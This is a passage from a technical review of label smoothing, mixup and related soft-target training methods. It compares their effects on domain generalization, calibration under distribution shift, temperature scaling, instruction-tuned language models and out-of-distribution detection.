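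Later comparisons are also mixed. *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024) reports 84.8% for mixup and 86.2% for plain training on PACS, with almost no difference on VLCS. *HMOE* (2022) re-ran the benchmark starting from a better pre-trained ResNet-50, and mixup across domains ranked second among all methods. The starting network may therefore matter as much as the dataset.

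### The 2022 challenge entry

*Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry that combined CutMix, mixup and label smoothing and won a contest on new domains. The contest used NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts, with 88,866 training images in 60 classes. The entry alternated at random between CutMix and mixup, both with a Beta parameter of 0.4, and used ε = 0.1 for label smoothing. It scored 88.2% on the public test set and 75.7% on the private one.

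Chen and colleagues added their techniques one after another and measured accuracy on the public test set.

| Step | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 56.6% |
| Training at several picture sizes | 64.3% |
| CutMix and mixup | 76.5% |
| Random single-picture alterations | 78.9% |
| Averaging predictions over altered test pictures | 80.5% |
| Also predicting four broad categories | 81.5% |
| Larger pictures | 84.1% |
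| Longer training | 86.9% |
| Combining several networks | 88.2% |

CutMix and mixup together brought the largest gain, 12.2 points, so they can help a great deal in new contexts. This result may differ from DomainBed's because the entry used no large pre-trained models, and a network trained on fewer than 90,000 images is more likely to overfit.

The ablation does not show how much of the 12.2 points came from CutMix and how much from mixup, and it has no row for label smoothing, so it gives no evidence about smoothing's contribution. The gain from each technique might also depend on the order of the steps. Chen and colleagues did not report accuracy on familiar contexts for each step, so CutMix and mixup may have improved object recognition in both familiar and new contexts without narrowing the gap between them.

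## Calibration when the data shift

Suppose softer training targets lower a classifier's average confidence from 95% to 85%. The table shows how this affects calibration at two levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Confidence of 95% | Confidence of 85% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 15 points too high | 5 points too high |
| 92% | 3 points too high | 7 points too low |

Both rows can describe the same classifier. If it gets 92% of familiar pictures right and 80% of foggy ones, with the same confidence on both, softer targets make its calibration worse on familiar pictures and better on foggy ones.

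Softened targets favour finite logit gaps, which correct overconfidence but also lower the confidence of a network that was not already overconfident. Combining two such methods can easily lower confidence too much. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Chun and colleagues, for example, adding label smoothing to mixup nearly doubled the calibration error.

### The early case for mixup

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) compared mixup with hard labels, label smoothing and the confidence penalty. The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and three text datasets. Mixup generally had the lowest calibration error on the smaller image datasets. On ImageNet, its error was lower than label smoothing's with a ResNeXt-101 network but not with a ResNet-50.

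Their ResNet-18 results depend heavily on how strongly the targets are softened. The weaker mixup setting is α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.12% | 2.3% | 78.28% | 4.9% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51% | 8.9% | 79.08% | 6.6% |
| Mixup, weaker | 96.16% | 1.9% | 79.57% | 3.5% |
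| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 10.0% | 79.54% | 9.1% |

Mixup with α = 1, the value used for CIFAR in the original mixup experiments, made the network underconfident and raised its calibration error on both datasets. Label smoothing raised the error too, although Müller and colleagues had found that it removed most of the calibration error of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. Their network had an error of 15% without smoothing, so there was much more overconfidence to correct.

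ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so Thulasidasan and colleagues also defined an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{conf}(B_m)\,\max\big(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m),\, 0\big)$$

This error kept falling as α rose, while ECE was lowest at α between 0.2 and 0.4 and then climbed.

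They also tested whether the mixed labels were necessary by blending the images as usual but giving each blend the hard label of the image with the larger share. Training this way lost the calibration benefit. They concluded that hard labels are one cause of overconfidence and that blending images is not enough to remove it.

These comparisons used familiar data. A smaller experiment added random noise to STL-10 images in increasing steps. As the noise grew, the mixup network's confidence fell gradually, much as its accuracy did. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first and then rose again, even though the images were becoming less recognisable.

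Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021) prove in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models. The proof covers simplified models, so it doesn't establish which α is safe for a deep network.

### Mixup combined with ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, and the average is less confident when they disagree. If three networks give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and a fourth gives it 0.05, the ensemble gives it 0.725. Ensembles therefore reduce overconfidence without changing the labels.

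In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of ensemble with mixup: separately trained networks, BatchEnsemble (whose members share most of their weights), and repeated predictions from one network with random units switched off. With all three, mixup raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR pictures and made calibration worse. The table gives the calibration error of BatchEnsemble with four members.

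| Training of the members | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.8% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| Mixup | 6.4% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| Mixup on overconfident classes only | 1.2% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| AugMix | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 7.1% |

As in the opening example, mixup more than tripled the calibration error on familiar pictures but reduced it on corrupted ones, by more than half on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles were still overconfident on corrupted pictures, so lowering their confidence further helped. On ImageNet, mixup raised the error on familiar pictures only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

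Wen and colleagues argue that mixup conflates two kinds of uncertainty. An ensemble's predictions already reflect uncertainty about which network is right, and softened labels add uncertainty about the data, even though the labels in these benchmarks are mostly unambiguous. Label smoothing had the same effect in their CIFAR-10 ensembles, especially with ε of 0.2 or more.

Their remedy, CAMixup, compares accuracy and confidence for each class on held-out pictures after every pass through the data, then applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. Cars and ships, which are easy to recognise, got mixup in fewer than 10% of passes, and cats and dogs in more than 80%. CAMixup removed the harm on familiar pictures and kept nearly all the benefit on corrupted ones (third row). It worked less well with separately trained networks, whose calibration error on familiar CIFAR-100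 pictures was 2.1% with ordinary training, 9.4% with mixup and 5.2% with CAMixup.

AugMix, which uses hard labels, had the lowest calibration error on corrupted images in both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also raised accuracy on them from 77.5% to 89.5%. Better accuracy is another way to improve calibration under shift, because a network that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction to its confidence.

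### Temperature scaling after mixup

Temperature scaling, the correction that Müller and colleagues compared with label smoothing, divides every logit of a trained network by the same number $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The usual procedure picks the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest hard-label loss on held-out images. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top probability is 0.867 at $T = 1$. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.665 and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.982, but the predicted class stays the same.

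Because temperature scaling takes so little computation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* that a fair comparison of training methods should include it. They trained four sizes of ResNet on four datasets with three values of α, which gave 48 comparisons between mixup and ordinary training. Mixup was better calibrated in about 60% of them before temperature scaling, but worse in about 82% afterward. The table shows the calibration error of a ResNet-50 before and after scaling. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

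| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 2.67% → 0.87% | 13.7% → 1.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.99% → 0.79% | 11.5% → 0.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5% → 2.41% | 7.44% → 2.66% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5% → 1.23% | 7.44% → 1.65% |

The remaining differences are at most 0.42 points for this network, much smaller than the effect of temperature scaling itself. There were exceptions, mostly on CIFAR-100, where all four networks trained with α = 0.1 stayed better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts. Still, mixup's large advantage on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet mostly disappears once both networks are temperature-scaled.

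Two hypothetical networks show why one can be easier to correct than another. Each sorts pictures into two classes. Half the pictures are easy and half are hard, and both networks get 99% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right.

| | Confidence on easy pictures | Confidence on hard pictures | ECE | Lowest ECE at any temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0.9999 | 0.845 | 0.077 | 0 |
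| Network B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.094 |

Network A is overconfident on both easy and hard pictures, and a temperature of 2 corrects both. Network B is underconfident on easy pictures and overconfident on hard ones, so any temperature that improves its calibration on one kind worsens it on the other. CAMixup and the picture-by-picture smoothing proposed by Bahavan and colleagues are both meant to avoid this mixture of errors during training.

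Wang and colleagues blame the softened labels for mixup's worse calibration after scaling. When they mixed only the labels, the average calibration error after scaling was higher than with ordinary training on all four datasets. When they mixed the images but kept hard labels, it was lower on three of the four. Mixed labels were the source of mixup's calibration benefit in the 2019 experiment, where the networks were not corrected after training, but they are probably also why mixup does worse once networks are corrected. The networks trained on mixed images with hard labels were less accurate than those trained with full mixup.

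Their own method tries to keep mixup's accuracy without its soft labels. It blends the same two pictures twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and assumes that the outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ are blended in the same proportions. It can then solve for the output that belongs to the first picture:

$$\hat{y}_A = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)\,f_2}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}$$

The loss compares this recovered output with the picture's own hard label. The version that also separates features inside the network raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 3.4 points on all four datasets, compared with ordinary training, and slightly lowered the corrected calibration error on each.

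*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms that mixup can be worse than ordinary training after temperature scaling. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) gives a theoretical exception for classes that overlap, where the same input could belong to more than one class. Chidambaram and Ge prove that temperature scaling works less well as the overlap grows, and that with many classes it becomes no better than random guessing, while a modified form of mixup can still give reasonable calibration. Mixup also did significantly better than ordinary training on image benchmarks when they added label noise to create overlap. The case for mixed labels is therefore stronger when the true labels are ambiguous.

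### Why a correction can fail after a shift

A more basic limit of temperature scaling is that it sets $T$ from familiar data, and the right value may be different after a shift. If accuracy falls but confidence does not, the network needs a higher temperature. According to Wen and colleagues, the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues had already shown that the benefits of temperature scaling do not extend to shifted data. In their own tests, Wen and colleagues found that adding it to CAMixup improved calibration on ordinary pictures but not on corrupted ones.

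Scaling can worsen calibration on shifted data when a network starts out underconfident, as some recent ones do, because it raises the network's confidence. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling cut the calibration error of ConvNeXt on ImageNet from 9.4% to 1.6%. But as corruptions became more severe, accuracy fell, and the original underconfidence helped offset the drop. For the EVA network, scaling raised the calibration error by 1.8 points at the second-highest severity and by 3.4 points at the highest.

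Results were similar on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, where the uncorrected calibration error of the three recent networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of three older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. After fine-tuning on pictures of skin lesions, however, even the recent networks became worse calibrated as corruption increased. Hekler and colleagues therefore attribute the recent networks' advantage more to their training, particularly pre-training on huge numbers of similar pictures, than to their design.

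The broadest evidence on realistic shifts comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 networks on eight tasks, with shifts such as new mammography scanners, new staining methods for tissue slides and wildlife cameras in new places. When outputs were not recalibrated after training, networks trained with both label smoothing (ε = 0.05) and the confidence penalty had the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, the error was half that of ordinary training. Neither method was as consistent alone. Both lower confidence, so combining them probably helps by lowering it further. However, the combination often made calibration worse on data like the training set.

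With a correction applied after training, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Adding pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit the correction did improve calibration under shift. About one texture for every ten ordinary held-out pictures was enough. The textures presumably raise the fitted temperature, because they give the network no good basis for a confident prediction. Here too, calibration sometimes got worse on familiar data, and in ensembles it often got worse under shift as well.

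Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that softened targets are unnecessary for calibration if a later correction is possible. For ensembles, they recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging. They also find that networks fine-tuned from large pre-trained models are better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whatever the correction.

Mixup's training pictures don't look like real ones, which may be another problem. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that a network can learn suitable confidence on blended or pasted pictures but fail to carry it over to real photographs. It proposes mixing the meaning of two classes while keeping each object whole.

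### Fine-tuned language models

Label smoothing shows the same trade-off in text. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pre-trained on large amounts of text, with hard labels and with ε = 0.1. They tested each model on its own task and on a different dataset for the same task:

- **Inference:** deciding whether one sentence follows from another, first on SNLI and then on MNLI, which covers other kinds of writing.
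- **Paraphrase:** deciding whether two texts mean the same, first with questions from the website Quora and then with tweets.
- **Common sense:** picking the most plausible continuation out of four, first on SWAG and then on HellaSWAG, a version designed to defeat models of this kind.

The table gives the average calibration error over five runs.

| Test data | BERT, hard labels | BERT, smoothing | RoBERTa, hard labels | RoBERTa, smoothing |
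| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (familiar) | 2.5% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Quora (familiar) | 2.7% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Tweets (shifted) | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| SWAG (familiar) | 2.5% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.9% | 2.1% |

Label smoothing worsened calibration in all six tests on familiar data but improved it in five of the six on shifted data. The exception was RoBERTa on MNLI, where its calibration error with hard labels was already low. The gain was largest on HellaSWAG, the hardest shift, where RoBERTa's accuracy with hard labels was 41.7%, compared with 82.5% on SWAG.

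In the same study, the best temperature for BERT trained with hard labels was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG. With two classes and a logit gap of 4, these temperatures give confidences of 0.98 and 0.75. Temperature scaling fitted on SWAG therefore barely changed BERT's confidence, and calibration error on HellaSWAG stayed near 13%. Scaling was enough on MNLI, where the shift was milder. It reduced the hard-label models' calibration error to 3.6% for BERT and 1.5% for RoBERTa, lower than label smoothing achieved.

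Temperature scaling raised the calibration error of the smoothed models in all six familiar tests, although a temperature fitted on similar data would normally lower it. The figures for smoothing and scaling together may therefore reflect how Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature.

### Instruction tuning

A chatbot usually begins as a base model, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. At each position in a response, the model is a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary, so label smoothing works as it does in image classification. With ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, each wrong token gets a target of about 0.0000004.

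Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident. They treat this as distribution shift, since test questions differ from the tuning examples. They tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with hard labels and with label smoothing (ε = 0.1). The table shows how calibration error on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, changes when smoothing replaces hard labels.

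| Tuning data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 13.4% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 7.3% | 34.3% → 12.5% |
| Tulu 3 | 9.6% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 34.1% → 2.0% |
| OpenHermes | 7.1% → 1.4% | 3.8% → 1.6% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

Accuracy changed by about one point at most. Calibration also improved in every test on HellaSwag and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. (The published HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma after tuning on Alpaca are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.) With hard labels, these models were clearly overconfident, unlike BERT and RoBERTa on their own tasks, so there was overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

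### The limits set by large vocabularies

Smoothing did less for small models. It improved the calibration of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but the benefit shrank for the version with 3 billion parameters and again for the one with 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a large vocabulary combined with a small hidden size, the length $D$ of the feature vector from which the model computes its logits. A shorter vector limits how large the logits can get. If the top token's logit can exceed the others by at most $g$, its probability is at most

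$$\frac{1}{1 + (|V|-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a gap of 12, this limit is 0.84 with 32,000 tokens and 0.39 with 256,000. Their theorem puts a lower bound on the entropy of the output, which grows in proportion to $|V|\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}$, where ρ depends on the scale of the weights and features. A small model with a large vocabulary would then struggle to become overconfident, and smoothing can only lower confidence.

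The argument is plausible, but Gemma 2 2B does not fit it well. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues offer its softcapping, which compresses large logits towards a fixed maximum, as an explanation. But by their own reasoning, smaller logits should make a model less able to concentrate its probability. The bound also gives only the lowest entropy a model could reach, and its actual entropy may be much higher.

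Label smoothing can also take a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. The hard-label loss needs only the correct token's logit and one sum over the vocabulary, and memory-saving software takes advantage of this. Label smoothing also needs the average of all the logits, which such software often doesn't support. With a batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, or about 2.1 billion logits, a standard implementation of the smoothed loss used 28,000 megabytes of memory and a compiled one used 16,000. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that processes the logits in small blocks and keeps only running totals. It used 1,164 megabytes and took 73 milliseconds, compared with 62 milliseconds for the compiled version.

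### Calibration in other languages

Instruction data cover some languages far better than others. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether label smoothing during tuning also helps in languages that the tuning data lack. They used two translated sets of exam questions: MMLU-ProX, with 29 languages and up to ten answer options per question, and GlobalMMLU, with 42 languages and four options. The table gives the average calibration error of the base model, the model tuned with hard labels, and the model tuned with ε = 0.1.

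| Model and tuning data | MMLU-ProX: base | Hard | Smoothed | GlobalMMLU: base | Hard | Smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 4.0% | 17.1% | 8.7% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 15.0% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 15.0% | 12.9% | 10.7% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
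| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 14.3% | 15.9% | 15.3% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 14.3% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Label smoothing lowered calibration error in all twelve comparisons. On GlobalMMLU, it brought every model's error close to or below its base level. The gains on MMLU-ProX were smaller, and Llama's error there stayed at about 15%. Tuning with hard labels usually made calibration worse, but Mistral's error on MMLU-ProX fell.

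Tuning with hard labels made the models more confident, but no more accurate, on questions in Yoruba, a West African language absent from the tuning data. Label smoothing reduced this extra confidence without changing accuracy.

Smoothing lowered average accuracy by at most 0.2 points. In one case, Llama tuned on OpenHermes and tested on MMLU-ProX, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 35.0%. Such a large rise, with almost no change in calibration, suggests that the two training runs differed in something besides smoothing. Huang and colleagues warn that heavy smoothing can reduce accuracy.

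All the models in the two instruction-tuning studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far below the largest systems in use in 2026. The tests measure confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed list of answers, and do not cover long written responses or the confidence a chatbot states in words.

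## Detecting unfamiliar classes and rejecting likely errors

A classifier trained on cats and dogs should reject a picture of an aeroplane. It should also decline to answer when it is about to mistake a cat for a dog. Both tasks are usually done by computing a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and rejecting any input that scores below a threshold. Out-of-distribution detection requires familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones, while selective classification requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones. Lowering every score by the same amount helps with neither task, because the ranking stays the same.

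Softer targets can also make the ranking worse. Suppose the score is a picture's largest logit, and it is normally distributed among familiar pictures (mean $\mu_f$, standard deviation $\sigma_f$) and among unfamiliar ones (mean $\mu_u$, standard deviation $\sigma_u$). Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_f - \mu_u}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_u^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical network before and after several possible changes, with standard deviations in brackets.

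| Change to the top logits | Familiar | Unfamiliar | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 (2) | 5 (2) | 0.96 |
| All fall by 4 | 6 (2) | 1 (2) | 0.96 |
| Familiar fall by 4, unfamiliar by 1 | 6 (2) | 4 (2) | 0.76 |
| Familiar shrink by 40%, unfamiliar by 20% | 6 (1.2) | 4 (1.6) | 0.84 |
| Same means, much narrower spread | 6 (0.8) | 4 (0.8) | 0.96 |

In the third row, the average top logit falls from 10 to 6 on familiar pictures but only from 5 to 4 on unfamiliar ones, and AUROC drops from 0.96 to 0.76. This drop depends on the standard deviation staying at 2. If it fell to 0.8, AUROC would still be 0.96. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing pulls training pictures into tighter clusters, so average logits alone aren't enough to tell whether it harms detection.

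### More accurate networks that detect less

The TorchVision library offers older and newer versions of many trained image classifiers. The newer versions are more accurate but worse at detecting unfamiliar classes, and Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) investigated why in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the newer training recipe raised accuracy from 76.18% to 80.92% but lowered AUROC, with the maximum logit as the score, from 83.02% to 72.84%. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, the older network accepted 53% of unfamiliar ones and the newer network accepted 85%. They found the same pattern in other convolutional networks and in transformers.

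To find out why the newer recipe made detection worse, Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, adding one part of the recipe at a time. Detection barely changed when they added random erasing (which blanks out part of a picture), TrivialAugment, longer training, a different weight decay or averaging of the network's weights over time. Label smoothing and mixup each made detection much worse. Mixup, for example, raised accuracy from 86.37% to 86.87% but lowered AUROC from 87.00% to 84.00%. Using all four changes to the pictures and labels together lowered AUROC about as much as the full recipe did. They did not test CutMix separately.

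The damage was mostly in the logits. The nearest-neighbour score ignores them and uses the feature vector $x$ from the layer before:

$$S(x) = -\|x - x_{(k)}\|$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the feature vector of the $k$-th closest training picture, so a picture far from all the training data gets a low score. With this score, no single part of the recipe changed AUROC by more than about one point on the 200-class data. On full ImageNet, the newer ResNet-50 lost 0.73 points with this score and 10.18 with the maximum logit.

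### Why the top logits move closer together

Xiong and colleagues explain the loss with two propositions. The first compares one step of gradient descent on ordinary targets with one step on softened targets. If $m$ is the class with the largest logit and $\Delta z_m$ is the change in that logit, then

$$\Delta z_m - \Delta z_m^{\text{soft}} \;\propto\; \frac{\partial L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial z_m} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m} \;\ge\; 0$$

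The top logit therefore grows less, or falls more, with softened targets. For label smoothing, this holds only when the top class is correct. When it is wrong, the difference between the two slopes is −ε/K, so the inequality fails. This exception has little effect on the average logit, because most training pictures are classified correctly by the later stages of training. For mixup, if the network gave the same output for the mixed and unmixed pictures, the difference would be the partner's share of the label, 1 − λ.

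A lower top logit does no harm by itself, as the second row of the table above shows. The second proposition gives a condition under which it does. Suppose softened targets shrink the top logit by a share $r_f$ on familiar pictures and $r_u$ on unfamiliar ones. A familiar picture with original score $s_f$ still ranks at least as high as an unfamiliar one with original score $s_u$ only if

$$s_u \le s_f\left(1 - \frac{r_f - r_u}{1 - r_u}\right)$$

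If $r_f$ is larger than $r_u$, the bracket is below 1, so some familiar pictures no longer rank higher. With shares of 40% and 20%, the bracket is 0.75. The fourth row of the table shows this case, where the spreads shrink along with the means and AUROC falls to 0.84 instead of 0.76.

Neither proposition proves that logits must shrink by a larger percentage on familiar pictures than on unfamiliar ones, but measurements on the 200-class data showed this pattern for label smoothing and mixup. Both methods lowered the top logit by a larger percentage on familiar pictures, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed it. The drop is probably larger on familiar pictures because training acts on them directly, and on unfamiliar ones only through what the two have in common.

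### Retraining the last layer

AugDelete, the first repair Xiong and colleagues propose, retrains only the network's last layer, because that layer produces the logits, where the damage is greatest. It runs the training images through the trained network once, stores their feature vectors, and trains a new last layer on them with hard labels and no mixing. Using 10% of the training images gave a large improvement, and the benefit levelled off at 20% to 30%.

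The next table gives AUROC for the ImageNet ResNet-50. ASH prunes and rescales the features before computing a logit-based score. NNGuide multiplies a logit-based score by the input's similarity to the nearest training images.

| Score | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer recipe and AugDelete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | 83.08% |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | 81.70% |
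| Nearest neighbour | 80.64% | 79.91% | 79.91% |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | 77.54% |

AugDelete restored the AUROC of the maximum logit while keeping accuracy at 80.31%, more than four points above the older network. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, the repaired network still accepted 63% of unfamiliar ones, ten points more than the older network. AugDelete does not change the features, so it cannot change the nearest-neighbour result, and NNGuide stayed nine points below its original level. Softened targets therefore also do some damage to the features that AugDelete does not repair.

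### The dispute over mixup

In the study where they favoured mixup for calibration, Thulasidasan and colleagues also trained networks on STL-10 and tested them on random noise and on ImageNet pictures from categories absent from the training data. The networks trained with mixup were less overconfident on both, which suggested that mixup makes a network's uncertainty more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

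Pinto and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found that mixup gives high-entropy predictions for almost every picture, including familiar ones, which makes familiar and unfamiliar pictures harder to tell apart. A network can become less confident about unfamiliar pictures and still get worse at detecting them if its confidence in familiar ones falls at least as much. The two studies used different networks and training data, so each result may hold in its own setting.

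Most of the other evidence supports Pinto and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, Chun and colleagues found that mixup more than doubled the detection error, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that it lowered AUROC by six points. Xiong and colleagues' tests extend the finding to ImageNet pictures.

Pinto and colleagues think mixup raises entropy everywhere because λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network hardly ever trains on an unmixed image with a hard label. This argument is weaker when α is small, because many mixtures are then almost entirely one image and have nearly hard labels.

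### RegMixup and its entropy barrier

Their remedy, RegMixup, trains on each unmixed picture as well as on a mixture. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss for picture $x_i$ is

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \eta\,\text{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The weight η is usually 1, and results depend little on it. The first term trains the network to be confident on real pictures. The second term uses an α of 10 or 20, which makes most mixtures close to even. A nearly even blend of a cat and a lorry resembles nothing in the training set, so it can serve as an example of an unfamiliar input. Its target divides the probability almost equally between the two classes.

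Pinto and colleagues tested the effect by blending 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes, each at 20 evenly spaced weights. A network with ordinary training gave low-entropy predictions at every weight. Mixup raised entropy at almost every weight. The RegMixup network had low entropy near the two real pictures and high entropy between them, which Pinto and colleagues call an entropy barrier.

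They then compared the three kinds of training by using each to train a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The last three rows give AUROC for detecting images from other datasets.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Mixup | RegMixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 96.14% | 97.01% | 97.46% |
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 76.60% | 81.68% | 83.13% |
| Detecting CIFAR-100 | 88.61% | 83.17% | 89.63% |
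| Detecting SVHN | 96.00% | 87.53% | 96.72% |
| Detecting Tiny-ImageNet | 86.44% | 84.02% | 90.19% |

Mixup improved accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures but made detection worse on all three unfamiliar datasets, by as much as 8.5 points. RegMixup kept the accuracy gains and detected unfamiliar pictures slightly better than ordinary training did. Its targets for the mixtures are softer on average than those of standard mixup with a small α, so soft targets do not always harm detection. Good detection seems to depend on keeping a clear contrast between confident predictions on real pictures and uncertain ones on mixtures.

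An earlier method from the same researchers, Mix-MaxEnt, makes that contrast more extreme. Like RegMixup, it keeps the ordinary loss on unmixed images, but for blends of two classes it maximises the entropy of the network's output instead of fitting a mixed label. With ten classes, the ideal output for an even blend of a cat and a dog is 0.1 for every class, an entropy of 2.30, whereas RegMixup's is 0.5 each for cat and dog, an entropy of 0.69.

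RegMixup's advantage over ordinary training is less clear on ImageNet. On the 200-class subset, Xiong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.97% for RegMixup and 87.00% for ordinary training, so RegMixup avoided the harm from mixup but brought no gain. They used the maximum logit as the detection score, which may partly explain the lack of gain. Suppose a clean cat picture has a logit of 10 for cat and 0 for everything else, while a blend has 10 for both cat and dog and 0 for the rest. The blend has much higher entropy but the same maximum logit, so an entropy barrier does not guarantee that the maximum logit can separate the two.

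### Forcing real and mixed pictures apart

Xiong and colleagues' second repair, AugRevise, adds a term to RegMixup's loss that separates the logits directly. It compares the sum of exponentiated logits for the unmixed picture, $A = \sum_k e^{z_k}$, with the same sum for the mixture, $\tilde{A}$:

$$P = \frac{\tilde{A}}{A + \tilde{A}}, \qquad P_\lambda = \frac{w}{w+1}, \qquad w = \max(\lambda,\, 1-\lambda)$$

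The added loss is the cross-entropy between $P$ and its target $P_\lambda$, so it is lowest when $\tilde{A} = wA$. For an even blend, $w$ is 0.5, so the mixture's sum should be half the real picture's sum. For a 90:10 blend, it should be nine-tenths. The formula fixes the ratio between the sums, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as fixing the ratio between the maximum logits. At the target ratio, the logarithms of the two sums differ by at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

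AugRevise also keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and retrains the last layer at the end. The table compares it with ordinary training, using the maximum logit for detection.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, AugRevise | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, AugRevise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.26% | 82.10% | 80.36% | 83.69% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 86.37% | 87.67% | 87.00% | 87.88% |
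| ImageNet, all classes | 76.18% | 77.70% | 83.02% | 84.77% |

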